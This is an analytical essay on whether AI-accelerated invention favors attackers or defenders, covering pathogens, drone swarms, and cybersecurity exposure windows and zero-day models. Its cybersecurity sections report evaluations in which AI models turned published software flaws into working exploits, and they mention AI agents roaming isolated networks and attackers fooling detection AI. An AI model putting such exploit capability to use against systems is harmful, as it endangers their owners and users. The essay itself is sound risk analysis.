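# Whether defenses keep pace when AI speeds up the invention of both dangerous and protective technologies

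## What the question is and how to measure the gap

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do a large share of the world's scientific research, and do it much faster than people can. New weapons and the protections against them could then arrive within a few years of each other. People who study AI risks disagree about whether this would help attackers or defenders. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after an invention, when somebody has to build it, distribute it and persuade others to use it.

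Suppose a laboratory has a promising vaccine design within weeks of reading a new pathogen's genome. Before the vaccine can protect a population, researchers have to test it in animals and then in people, regulators have to approve it, factories have to fill hundreds of millions of vials, health services have to get the doses to clinics, and patients have to agree to the injection. The COVID-19 vaccines went through these same stages unusually quickly. An attacker needs far less. One group that can grow and release the pathogen may be enough, because an infection, unlike a vaccine, spreads by itself. Faster research shortens one stage of the defense but may not shorten the others.

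### The offense-defense balance

The older literature on attack and defense comes from the study of war. In the 1970s, scholars of international relations asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. If it must spend more, each side has reason to keep arming. They separately asked whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has, a question that matters most in a crisis.

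Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent 100 million dollars and an attacker would need 300 million to win, the ratio is three and the defender has the advantage. At a ratio of one half, an attacker can beat a defender who has spent twice as much. Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured, and they thought the critics exaggerated the difficulty. History gave the critics some support, since most European leaders before 1914 expected a short war that the attacker would win, but trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage.

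Attacks on computers or on public health do not take territory, so from here on the offense-defense balance means, more loosely, how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. Success might mean a stolen database, a blackout or an epidemic. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, also replace the single state that defended in the older theory with society as a whole, because the effects of releasing an advanced AI system spread everywhere. They regard AI as mostly neutral between attack and defense. The same system may favor attackers in one application and defenders in another.

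They think attackers often start ahead, since exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Defenders have to get many parties to cooperate, fit protective measures into many different systems and keep adapting them. They support this with an analogy to computer security and examples such as deepfakes, which are hard to counter and can be made with accessible tools. This evidence makes their view a reasonable starting assumption, but it falls well short of measuring the attackers' advantage.

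A ratio of costs also leaves out timing. A vaccine can be very cheap per person, and far cheaper than the attack it guards against, but still reach most people after the epidemic. Assessing how faster research affects safety therefore requires measuring time as well as money.

### A century of research in a decade

Compression means that the same inventions arrive in far less calendar time because AI does much of the research. Most discussions start from a forecast by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate the speed by imagining the inventions of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925, which would leave about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. They think a century of progress in a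 decade, or even faster, is "more likely than not" unless the world agrees to slow AI down.

They base their argument on comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold and models become about ten times more efficient at using it. AI effort starts from a low base, but once it matches the human total, the combined effort grows nearly as fast as AI effort alone.

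To turn research effort into technology, they borrow an equation from the economics of growth. With A for the level of technology and S for research effort:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work when many work at once. The exponent β, set at 2.4, allows for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. When research effort grows steadily, technology grows at λ/β times the same rate, so 4 percent annual growth in research effort yields 1.25 percent annual growth in technology. For technology to start growing ten times faster immediately, research effort must jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40 percent a year, which comes to roughly a 620-fold increase over ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it reaches parity with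 humans, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. That scenario assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger and that AI does not speed up its own improvement in a loop.

The main assumption is that AI research effort can substitute for human researchers. But much research consists of running experiments, some of which cannot start until others finish, and drug trials in people are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and raise their estimate of the effort required tenfold to account for it. They add that AI could design much better experiments and replace some with simulations, and that overall progress is an average across fields, so one slow field does not hold back the rest.

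Skeptics give more weight to the slow parts. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, includes the objection that no algorithm can run faster than its slowest component, so even one bottleneck would halt an explosion of self-improving AI. The conservative scenario doesn't include such an explosion, so the objection weakens the case for a century of progress in a decade less than one might expect. Other critics object to comparing growth rates because the comparison credits AI researchers with each year's gain in computing power but counts only the number of human researchers, though humans get better computers too. That criticism seems fair, but the gap between 620-fold and ten-million-fold leaves room for large errors, provided that AI can do researchers' work at all.

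Fast average progress across fields does not guarantee fast progress in the fields a defender needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the world could have its century of progress with none in medicine, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough. They expect slower gains in drug development than in those fields. In the opening example, computers can help design both the pathogen and the vaccine, but only the vaccine has to pass trials for safety and effectiveness. So symmetric invention, in which research on attack and research on defense speed up by the same factor, is a simplification, and in biology it probably makes the defender's position look better than it is.

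Defenses are most likely to fall behind at deployment. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the phrase "asymmetric acceleration" for the fact that people and institutions do not speed up along with technology. They observe that speeding up technology affects institutions in much the same way as slowing the institutions down. They compare a tenfold acceleration to a century in which technology advanced at its historical pace but everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The protections they list against engineered pathogens include germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in indoor spaces, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and a network to identify and track new pathogens. All of these depend on slow work, because people have to manufacture and install them.

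### A model of the gap

The model below is this reference's own, and it is deliberately crude. It uses four quantities, all in years.

- d is the year in which somebody invents a working defense.
- a is the year in which somebody invents the attack.
- L is the deployment lag, the time from a working defense to its use by enough people or systems to matter.
- P is the attacker's preparation time, from the invention of the attack to the first actor able to use it.

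The exposure window is the time during which an attack is usable and the defense is not yet widely deployed:

exposure window = (d + L) − (a + P)

The first bracket is the year when protection becomes widespread, and the second is the year when somebody can first carry out the attack. A negative result means protection came first by that many years.

Suppose engineers invent equipment in year 10 that cleans indoor air of any airborne pathogen, and installing it widely takes 15 years. In year 30, biologists learn how to make a dangerous new pathogen, and one year later some group can use it. Protection is widespread in year 25 and the attack is usable in year 31, so the exposure window is minus six years, meaning that protection is in place six years before the attack is possible. Now suppose research goes ten times faster, while installation and the attacker's preparation take as long as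 before. The equipment is invented in year 1 and the pathogen in year 3. The attack is usable in year 4, but protection isn't widespread until year 16, which leaves 12 years of exposure. The window opens because installation still takes 15 years, while the gap between the two inventions has shrunk from 20 years to two.

A vaccine for one particular pathogen is a different case, because researchers can hardly design it before they know the pathogen. Suppose the attack is invented in year 20 and the vaccine in year 22. If attackers need two years to prepare and the vaccine takes ten years to deploy, the exposure window runs from year 22 to year 32, or ten years. If research goes ten times faster but preparation and deployment don't, the attack is invented in year 2 and the vaccine in year 2.2, so the window runs from year 4 to year 12.2, or 8.2 years. Faster research shortens the window only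 a little because waiting for the vaccine's invention was a small part of the delay.

| Exposure window, in years | Ordinary pace | Research ten times faster | Every stage ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense first (d = 10, a = 30, L = 15, P = 1) | −6 | 12 | −0.6 |
| Attack first (a = 20, d = 22, L = 10, P = 2) | 10 | 8.2 | 1 |

The last column shows what happens if deployment and preparation speed up as much as research does. Events keep the same order and every interval shrinks in proportion, so a defense that would have arrived in time still does. But the margin is only about seven months, and a single delayed factory could use that up.

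A rearrangement of the formula makes the pattern easier to see. If research speeds up by a factor s and nothing else changes, then:

exposure window = (L − P) − (a − d)/s

Faster research shrinks the last term, so the window approaches L minus P regardless of which technology is invented first. That limit is 14 years in the air-cleaning example and 8 years in the vaccine example. Speeding up research therefore shortens exposure if the attack would have come first, and lengthens it only if the defense would have come first and people would have used the interval to spread it.

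Defenses can fall behind even if research speeds up by much less than tenfold. In the air-cleaning example, research that is a little over 1.4 times faster uses up the defense's six-year lead. If research is ten times faster, closing the gap requires widespread protection by year 4. Installation that used to take 15 years would then have to take three, so deployment must become at least five times faster. If AI also cuts the attacker's preparation from a year to about five weeks, deployment must become roughly seven times faster.

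Whether a society uses the interval between the two inventions matters as much as their order. Suppose that in the same example nobody buys the air-cleaning equipment until the pathogen exists. Installation then starts in year 30, and the exposure window is 14 years. With research ten times faster, installation starts in year 3 and the window is still 14 years. Compression does not lengthen the window here because the society would not have used the interval anyway. How much to fear compression therefore depends partly on how likely one thinks governments and firms are to prepare early.

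Computer security provides an earlier version of the idea and a real case of a wasted interval. Schneier (2000), in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, described a "window of exposure" that lasts until a program's vendor has written a patch (a software change that removes a flaw) and users have installed it. He mentioned a series of credit card thefts in early 2000 that used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch a year and a half earlier, but the administrators of the affected sites had not installed it. The same issue cited a survey that found more than 100,000 computers still vulnerable six months after the large attacks of February 2000, which had flooded websites with traffic.

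Schneier's account includes two things the formula leaves out, and both affect how far one can trust the numbers. First, he measured exposure as the area under a curve showing how many people can exploit the flaw over time. A year in which three specialists know how to attack is much less dangerous than a year in which anybody can download a tool that does it, but both count as one year in the formula. Second, coverage, the share of people, machines or sites that a defense protects, climbs over time and may never reach 100 percent, so L depends on how much coverage counts as enough. Protecting half the population might be enough against a mildly contagious disease but useless against a highly contagious one.

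He also stressed that there is never only one flaw. Dozens or hundreds of windows overlap, some closing while others open. The same would be true of threats under compression, which makes the vaccine example less encouraging. If one such threat appears every ten years and each leaves a window of ten years, about one window is open at any time. If ten appear within a decade and each leaves a window of 8.2 years, about eight are open by the end of the decade. The same factories, regulators and clinics then have to handle eight threats at once instead of one, so L is unlikely to stay at ten years for each.

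People hold broadly four views on compression. The first is that it favors attackers, because it speeds up invention but not deployment. The second is that it favors defenders, either because AI speeds up deployment too or because, as both sides invest more, the defender can eventually cover the gaps an attacker needs. The third is that fast progress makes each year more dangerous but is still preferable, because the dangerous period would end sooner and the total risk might be lower. The fourth is that technology may not decide the balance, which may depend more on how governments, companies and armies organize themselves to use it. People in these camps disagree on several questions of fact: whether one unprotected target undoes the protection of the rest, whether programmers can fix software flaws as fast as AI finds them, and whether defenders get capable AI early enough to use a head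 start. They also disagree on how quickly protection against pathogens can reach people, whether owners can harden power grids and other physical infrastructure in time, what past wars suggest about attack and defense technologies that arrive close together, and whether the public will consent to intrusive defenses while those defenses can still help.

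## The view that fast invention favors attackers

Some people expect faster invention to favor attackers because an attack requires so little. An attacker picks the target and the moment, can tolerate failure, and needs nobody's permission. A defender has to keep ordinary services running, find the money, and get protection to everyone who might be attacked. So if faster research gives both sides new tools on the same day, the attacker will probably use them first.

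### What attackers can skip

The longest list of arguments for this view comes from computer security. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that other writers had made for an attacker's advantage and asked how AI would affect each. He also collected nine for a defender's advantage and concluded that the subject is too varied for a single answer.

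Much of the attacker's advantage comes from freedom of choice. Criminals who want a ransom can pick the hospital or school with the worst defenses. They can wait until somebody publishes a new flaw, or until a cold week when a power cut would hurt most. Once inside a network, they can choose to steal data or shut something down, while the defender must guard against both. Targets are also easy to find, since most organizations must be reachable online to offer their services. Lohn thinks AI might add to this freedom. Some industrial networks have no outside connection, so a human attacker can't steer a program once it is inside, but an AI agent could explore the network and choose its own next step.

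Attackers can also tolerate failure. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a thousand attempts a year produce one break-in a year on average. If AI lets attackers make ten thousand attempts a year, defenders must cut the success rate to one in ten thousand to keep break-ins at the same level. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that fixes a million weaknesses and a weaker offensive AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker has a way in if one of the thousand is missing from the million. If the defender has fixed 99.9 percent of all weaknesses and the attacker finds a thousand at random, the chance that at least one is still open is about 63 percent.

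That calculation is too favorable to the attacker, as Lohn recognizes. The defender's stronger AI may find every flaw that the attacker's weaker one finds, leaving the attacker with no flaws to exploit. Many attacks also require several flaws in sequence, and a failed attempt can reveal the attacker's methods.

Defenders have much less room for error than attackers. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries. After an event like that, a careful organization tests each update before installing it, which takes time. Defenders also need approvals. A government agency may wait months to buy a security tool or hire a specialist, and its staff may need a manager's consent to wipe an infected computer. An intruder can load an AI tool onto a classified network without any approval. Lohn infers that where bureaucracy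 limits how fast defenders can act, faster technical progress helps attackers more. This comes closest to a direct argument that compressing the time needed for invention favors attackers.

Proponents also point to weaknesses that many defenders share. Programmers reuse one another's code, so the same flaw can appear in thousands of products. A failure at one supplier can also spread to every organization that depends on it. AI could make this worse by repeating the same mistake across much of the world's software, although developers could ask it to vary its designs.

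### Organizations that are already behind

Large technology companies can afford to answer new attacks with new defenses. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) worry more about what they call "trailing-edge organizations," which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They argue that many of these organizations have escaped serious harm mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and have more rewarding uses for their time.

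AI could end that protection even if nothing about the organization changes. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes $5,000 of skilled labor and has a one in ten chance of earning a $20,000 ransom. The expected ransom is $2,000, less than the attack costs, so a sensible criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people carry out attacks and to remove some of the habits and traces that investigators use to identify culprits.

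They have good evidence that many organizations defend themselves slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. A survey by the network equipment company Cisco found that fewer than half of companies believed they were avoiding major incidents.

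They add two cases from 2017. The WannaCry attack locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than 4 billion dollars in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. At the credit reporting company Equifax, staff responded within days to a warning about a serious flaw but missed one old web application. Chinese state hackers used the flaw in that application to steal records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems, but it had not done so.

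The evidence for a coming wave of attacks is weaker. Both cases predate modern AI, and anyone looking for disasters will find badly defended companies. The forecast depends mostly on the economic argument that attackers' labor, rather than a lack of weak targets, limits the number of attacks. Murphy and Stone have some direct experience to support the forecast. One of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model now several generations old, to turn several serious published flaws into working attacks within hours, giving it only each flaw's public description and access to the program's change history. This makes faster attacks plausible but doesn't show how many people will launch them.

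### Laws and institutions

Governments face a similar difficulty, known as the "pacing problem", because technology tends to change faster than the laws and social norms that govern it. A 2018 Technology Liberation Front blog post, *three short responses to the pacing problem*, quotes the writer Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade to make this problem ten times as severe.

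Regulation that starts late may also never catch up. An essay on the same blog, Technology Liberation Front (2018), observes that people quickly come to rely on new tools and expect better ones, which makes it very hard for regulators to take them away later. It adds that American government has been losing its ability to adapt, which the journalist Jonathan Rauch called "demosclerosis." If so, the gap between technology and regulation would widen even if technology kept advancing at its present pace.

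The pacing problem matters for defense because some protections are themselves rules, such as limits on who may order dangerous genetic material, and others need a regulator's approval before use. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a new treaty or institution can take years to negotiate, and that very capable AI would not necessarily shorten this much. But the claim that technology changes exponentially while law changes incrementally summarizes many people's impressions, and nobody has measured the two speeds on a common scale. Governments can move quickly in an emergency, so their slowness is most worrying for protections that have to be in place before one begins.

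### When one small group is enough

Stolen records and locked files are costly, but people recover from them. Faster invention becomes far more dangerous if it also produces weapons that let a few people kill millions. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several candidates, including pathogens engineered to spread quickly and resist treatment, and armed drones the size of insects. A large aircraft hangar could hold one such drone for every person on Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a drone swarm is currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. They expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, although they don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

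The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. No government could keep the method secret for long, or remove glass and metal from the world. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists did not know that before they investigated.

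Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping dangerous individuals and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

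The more harm a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, some cities might be lost, but most would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years if five such people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

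Deterrence does not solve this, because a few people would act whatever the punishment. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Even halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so the number of attackers needed for a catastrophe could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one, a range of about 0.3 of a power of ten. The chance of that is about 10 percent if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and about 5 percent if it spans six.

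Bostrom's hypothesis concerns the level of technology, which slow research would also reach eventually. Speed matters because defenders can prepare between a discovery and its wide use. Bostrom suggests that only specialists might be able to use a new weapon for several years, giving laboratories time to screen their staff and others time to develop protection. AI that both speeds up research and coaches beginners would shorten that period. Some weapons may have no technological defense, which is one reason he turns to surveillance and global governance.

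### Many windows open at once

Under compression, threats would also arrive closer together, so more windows would overlap. A result from the mathematics of queues, called Little's law, gives the number open at a typical moment:

average number of open windows = arrival rate × average duration

The same rule works for a shop. If 20 customers enter every hour and stay for half an hour on average, about ten are inside at any time. The arrivals don't have to be evenly spaced, but the averages must be stable over a long period.

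This rule gives the counts in the earlier vaccine example. At the ordinary pace, 0.1 threats a year × 10 years = 1 open window. When research goes ten times faster, 1 threat a year × 8.2 years = about 8 open windows.

This crowding increases total exposure only if it slows responders. Ten threats with ten-year windows add up to 100 threat-years, while ten with 8.2-year windows add up to 82. If competition for the same laboratories and factories adds more than 1.8 years to the average window, the total rises above 100 and faster research no longer reduces exposure.

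A backlog could easily form. Deployment takes ten years in this example, so with one new threat a year, ten deployments have to run at once. If regulators, factories and clinics can handle only five at a time, they finish one every two years and the backlog grows by five each decade. Each later threat waits longer for a defense, and Little's law no longer gives a fixed number of threats waiting because there is no stable average.

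Murphy and Stone point out that many organizations with weak security already struggle to fill security jobs, and that a surge of attacks would leave them all competing for the same responders at once. More money would not help quickly. Equifax spent two years on a modernization plan before its breach and still missed several of the plan's main goals.

A defense that works against many threats would relieve much of the strain of handling them all at once. If most buildings already had equipment that removes any airborne pathogen, a new one would leave people exposed for a much shorter time, or not at all. The worst case for defenders is a series of threats that each need their own product, trials and distribution.

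### Which premise is weakest

Faster invention lengthens the time people are exposed to a given threat only if deployment speeds up much less than research and attackers adopt new methods quickly. The defense must also be one that, at the ordinary pace, would have come before the threat, early enough for people to install it.

Deployment will probably get faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect AI and robots to expand industry enormously, with output eventually doubling every few years or even months, which would make protective equipment much quicker to produce. Lohn thinks speed may sometimes help computer defenders more than attackers, because attackers are already fast and defenders have more room to improve. Officials could also approve future versions of a security product in advance, so that each new release does not need its own review. Still, the air-cleaning example in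 the previous section required installation to become at least five times faster. Some steps can speed up that much, but it seems less likely that every step will when people have to give their consent.

Critics reply that attackers face practical delays too. They have to get materials, learn techniques and avoid arrest, and their equipment can fail. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. The Soviet Union, with spies inside the American project, tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, as Bostrom notes, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group was believed ever to have had one. In the air-cleaning example with tenfold research, the window is 12 years if an attacker needs one year to prepare, three years if preparation takes ten, and disappears if it takes 13. The reply is much weaker for software, where an attacker may need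 only a laptop and AI can do more and more of the skilled work.

The weakest premise of this view is that defenses used to be invented before the threats they counter, and that people used the time in between to prepare. Murphy and Stone find that companies tend to raise security spending after a successful attack. If governments and firms generally behave this way, they lose little when faster invention shortens that time, as in the earlier case where nobody bought air-cleaning equipment until the pathogen existed. Evidence that defenders are slow to act therefore weakens the claim that slower invention would have protected them.

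The view that fast invention favors attackers still holds in part, because some defenders do use the time between a patch and an attack. Anyone who installed Microsoft's patch during the two months before WannaCry was safe from it. A business that installs every update within two weeks would have had weeks to spare, but if AI lets attackers exploit a flaw two days after its patch appears, the same business is exposed for up to 12 days. Shortening that time would therefore do the most harm to organizations that now prepare well, while those that never prepared would suffer mainly from the larger number of attacks.

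## The view that fast invention favors defenders

People who expect faster research to favor defenders accept that an attacker may need only one way in. But they point out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more money and control the systems under attack, so they may get more out of the same new tools. AI could also shorten the deployment lag by speeding up the testing and installation of defenses. If both sides keep getting better at finding weaknesses, defenders may eventually find nearly all of them. Like the case for attackers, this one rests mostly on computer security.

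### What defenders have that attackers lack

Defenders far outnumber attackers, because almost everyone who owns a computer has to defend it. Lohn thinks numbers help mainly because defenders share what they learn. When a security company recognizes a new attack on one customer, it can update every other customer's software to recognize it too. Attackers also share methods, but defenders can read the same forums and download the same tools, so an attacker who shares a method risks having it blocked. Attackers lose less by sharing hardware flaws, which are very hard to patch.

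All these defenders make up a large market for security products, so vendors compete to supply it and can spread their costs over many customers. Lohn notes that high spending on defense may make serious damage harder to cause, though some people take it as a sign that attackers have the advantage. The money also pays for better AI. A company can search a gigabyte of its software for flaws with the most capable model it can afford. An intruder in its network would have to run a small model on the company's machines or send the data elsewhere, and either could give the intruder away. Attackers don't face this problem with open-source code, which they can download and study on their own machines.

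Defenders can also inspect their own systems as closely as they like. They can record what enters a network, which programs run on it and what each user does. At present they throw much of this data away because their staff can't read it all, and only large organizations have staff watching overnight. AI could read far more of it, including for small firms. But defenders don't always know their own networks best. Rob Joyce, when he led the offensive hackers of the US National Security Agency, said his team put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. Attackers can also learn to deceive the AI used to detect them.

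Defenders also benefit from being able to work in the open. A bank can advertise for security staff and call the police, while its attackers risk arrest. Governments that hack each other risk retaliation. These risks restrain many attackers, though they did not prevent WannaCry. Lohn doubts that AI will directly change this advantage much, so although it helps defenders at any speed of invention, it is no reason to expect faster invention to help them more.

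A break-in usually takes several steps, and defenders have traditionally had the advantage of time to notice a long attack. If AI cuts an attack from months to days, they will get less warning, even if their own work speeds up by a larger factor. Lohn adds that an attack can go no faster than its slowest step, which limits how much attackers can gain from speed.

Compression helps defenders only if something improves more on their side, and the installation of updates is a good candidate. Lohn thinks installation is often much slower than it needs to be. Administrators have more updates than time, and they worry that a new one will crash something or force a restart. AI could work through the backlog and test each update for side effects, and programmers can already patch some software while it runs. L would then fall by more than P in the formula for the exposure window. Lohn offers this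 as a possibility and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

### Removing whole classes of weakness

Defenders of a computer network decide almost everything about it, while an army defending a hill can do little to change the terrain beyond digging trenches and laying mines. Network defenders choose which machines can reach each other, who may open which files and what software to run. They can refuse to connect something dangerous to the internet, and they can limit the damage from a successful attack by keeping backups, manual controls and paper ballots.

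They may also be able to design software that lacks certain weaknesses altogether. For some programs, engineers can prove mathematically that particular failures are impossible. Even a superhuman attacker can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, so each proof would leave defenders with fewer places to watch. Lohn also suggests that if expert AI becomes cheap, a small business could be harder to attack than a large one, since it has less software to protect. That would be a reversal for the badly defended organizations that Murphy and Stone worry about.

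Experience with memory errors suggests some caution. Programs in older languages such as C can accidentally read or write memory they should not touch, and attackers exploit these errors to take control. Newer "memory-safe" languages prevent most of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested a model that the AI company Anthropic had just announced. The model found a memory error in a memory-safe program of the kind that cloud companies use to keep their customers apart on shared machines. Memory-safe languages let programmers switch off the protection where code has to deal directly with hardware, and the error was in one of those places. The model could not turn the error into a full working attack, so the safer language may still have helped by leaving attackers less to exploit.

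Redesign is also slow, because somebody has to rewrite old programs and persuade their users to switch. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to speed up such switches, but a hospital with equipment that runs only on old software may have to wait until it can replace the equipment. AI could also remove some safeguards. If engineers build cars without steering wheels and factories without manual controls, nobody can take over when an attack disables the computer.

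### Defensive acceleration and the long run

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has made the best-known general case for speeding up defense. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that delaying technology does great harm but that AI deserves unusual care. His proposal, d/acc, is to speed up technology while favoring inventions that protect people over those that help someone do harm. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." The protections would cover biology, the physical world, computers and information.

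He is optimistic partly because later technology has often repaired the harm done by earlier technology, such as smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. But people lived with each of these problems for years before solving it, and a sufficiently destructive weapon would not allow them that time. His optimism also depends on people choosing to build defenses. If research on attack and defense speeds up by the same factor, as in symmetric invention, d/acc has not happened and gives no reason to expect defenders to gain.

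Carlini and colleagues expect powerful language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, although attackers could gain first if AI companies release the models carelessly. They compare the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but developers now routinely use fuzzers to protect important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course because developers will be able to use it to fix flaws before they release new code.

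The precedent is encouraging, but fuzzers mostly find flaws and leave people to turn them into attacks, while AI can increasingly do both. In March 2026 the same team wrote that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test, on a version of the Firefox browser without some of its usual protections, it turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. A month later the team reported 181 working attacks from Mythos Preview in the same test. The gap that favored defenders had largely disappeared within one generation of models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the view that its products will make the world safer, so the forecast needs an argument that doesn't depend on the company's judgment.

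### How more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) make such an argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They ask how the balance changes when both sides invest more. If a country builds a wall along half its border, the wall does little good, because an invader can go around the end. Spending twice as much completes the wall and makes it much more than twice as useful.

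Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's maintainers do not. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker spends effort A looking for them and the defender spends effort D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. They assume that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that every unit of effort is equally productive until no flaws are left.

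The attacker then finds min(N, A) flaws, which means A of them, or all N if A is larger than N. The defender finds min(N, D), so the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − min(N, D))/N. Multiplying the two gives the number of zero-days an attacker can expect to have:

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching a program with ten flaws, each finds the same number. When each finds two, the defender has an 80 percent chance of having missed any given flaw the attacker found, so the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days (flaws the defender has not found). The expected number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. The attacker therefore does best when both sides find half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern, in which more effort on both sides first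 helps the attacker and then the defender, offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The offense-defense balance moves in the same way. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs N/(N − D) units of effort. If the defender uses two units, the attacker needs 1.25, or about 63 percent as much. If the defender uses five, the attacker needs two, or 40 percent as much. If the defender uses nine, the attacker needs ten, which is more effort than the defender's. Once the defender uses more than nine, no amount of effort by the attacker is enough.

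A richer defender reaches safety sooner. If the defender always puts in twice the attacker's effort, the expected number of zero-days never exceeds 1.25, and it reaches zero when the attacker has put in only five units. Defenders' greater numbers and budgets could therefore become decisive, provided they spend the money on looking for flaws.

Compression would move both sides along this curve faster, and whether that helps defenders depends on where the two sides start. If each side now finds one of ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. Tripling both efforts raises that to 2.1. The number falls back to 0.9 at nine times the original effort, and defenders are better off than they were only beyond that point.

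Some evidence suggests that defenders started low on the curve. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that when defenders find a flaw, attackers have rarely found the same one, so looking for flaws does little to disarm attackers. The model implies the same when N is very large. If a program has 10,000 flaws and the defender finds 100, the attacker loses only 1 percent of the zero-days. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the most sophisticated study of such overlaps available in 2019 supported Rescorla, though not conclusively.

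AI may help defenders by making the two sides' discoveries more alike. When each side independently finds five flaws out of ten, they have 2.5 in common on average. If both use tools that notice the same kinds of mistake, they might have four in common, which leaves the attacker with one zero-day. If they find the same five, the attacker has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimized tools may well produce more overlap than people searching in their own ways, and that this could cancel out the attackers' early gains. For that reason, they consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

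### When the pattern holds

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee the pattern, although it can also occur without them:

- Local defense superiority. An attack on a point that the defender has fully covered achieves almost nothing. In software, this means that a flaw the defender knows about is no longer a zero-day.
- Defensive saturation. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
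- Gap exploitation. At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender has covered much less well.
- Aggregative success. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something significant if it succeeds at even one.

Their model of a ground invasion also satisfies all four. If both armies are small, the attacker can break through by massing troops at a weakly held place. As both armies become very large, the defender can hold the whole front in strength, and the attacker can no longer gain a big enough advantage anywhere because only so many troops can usefully fight in one place.

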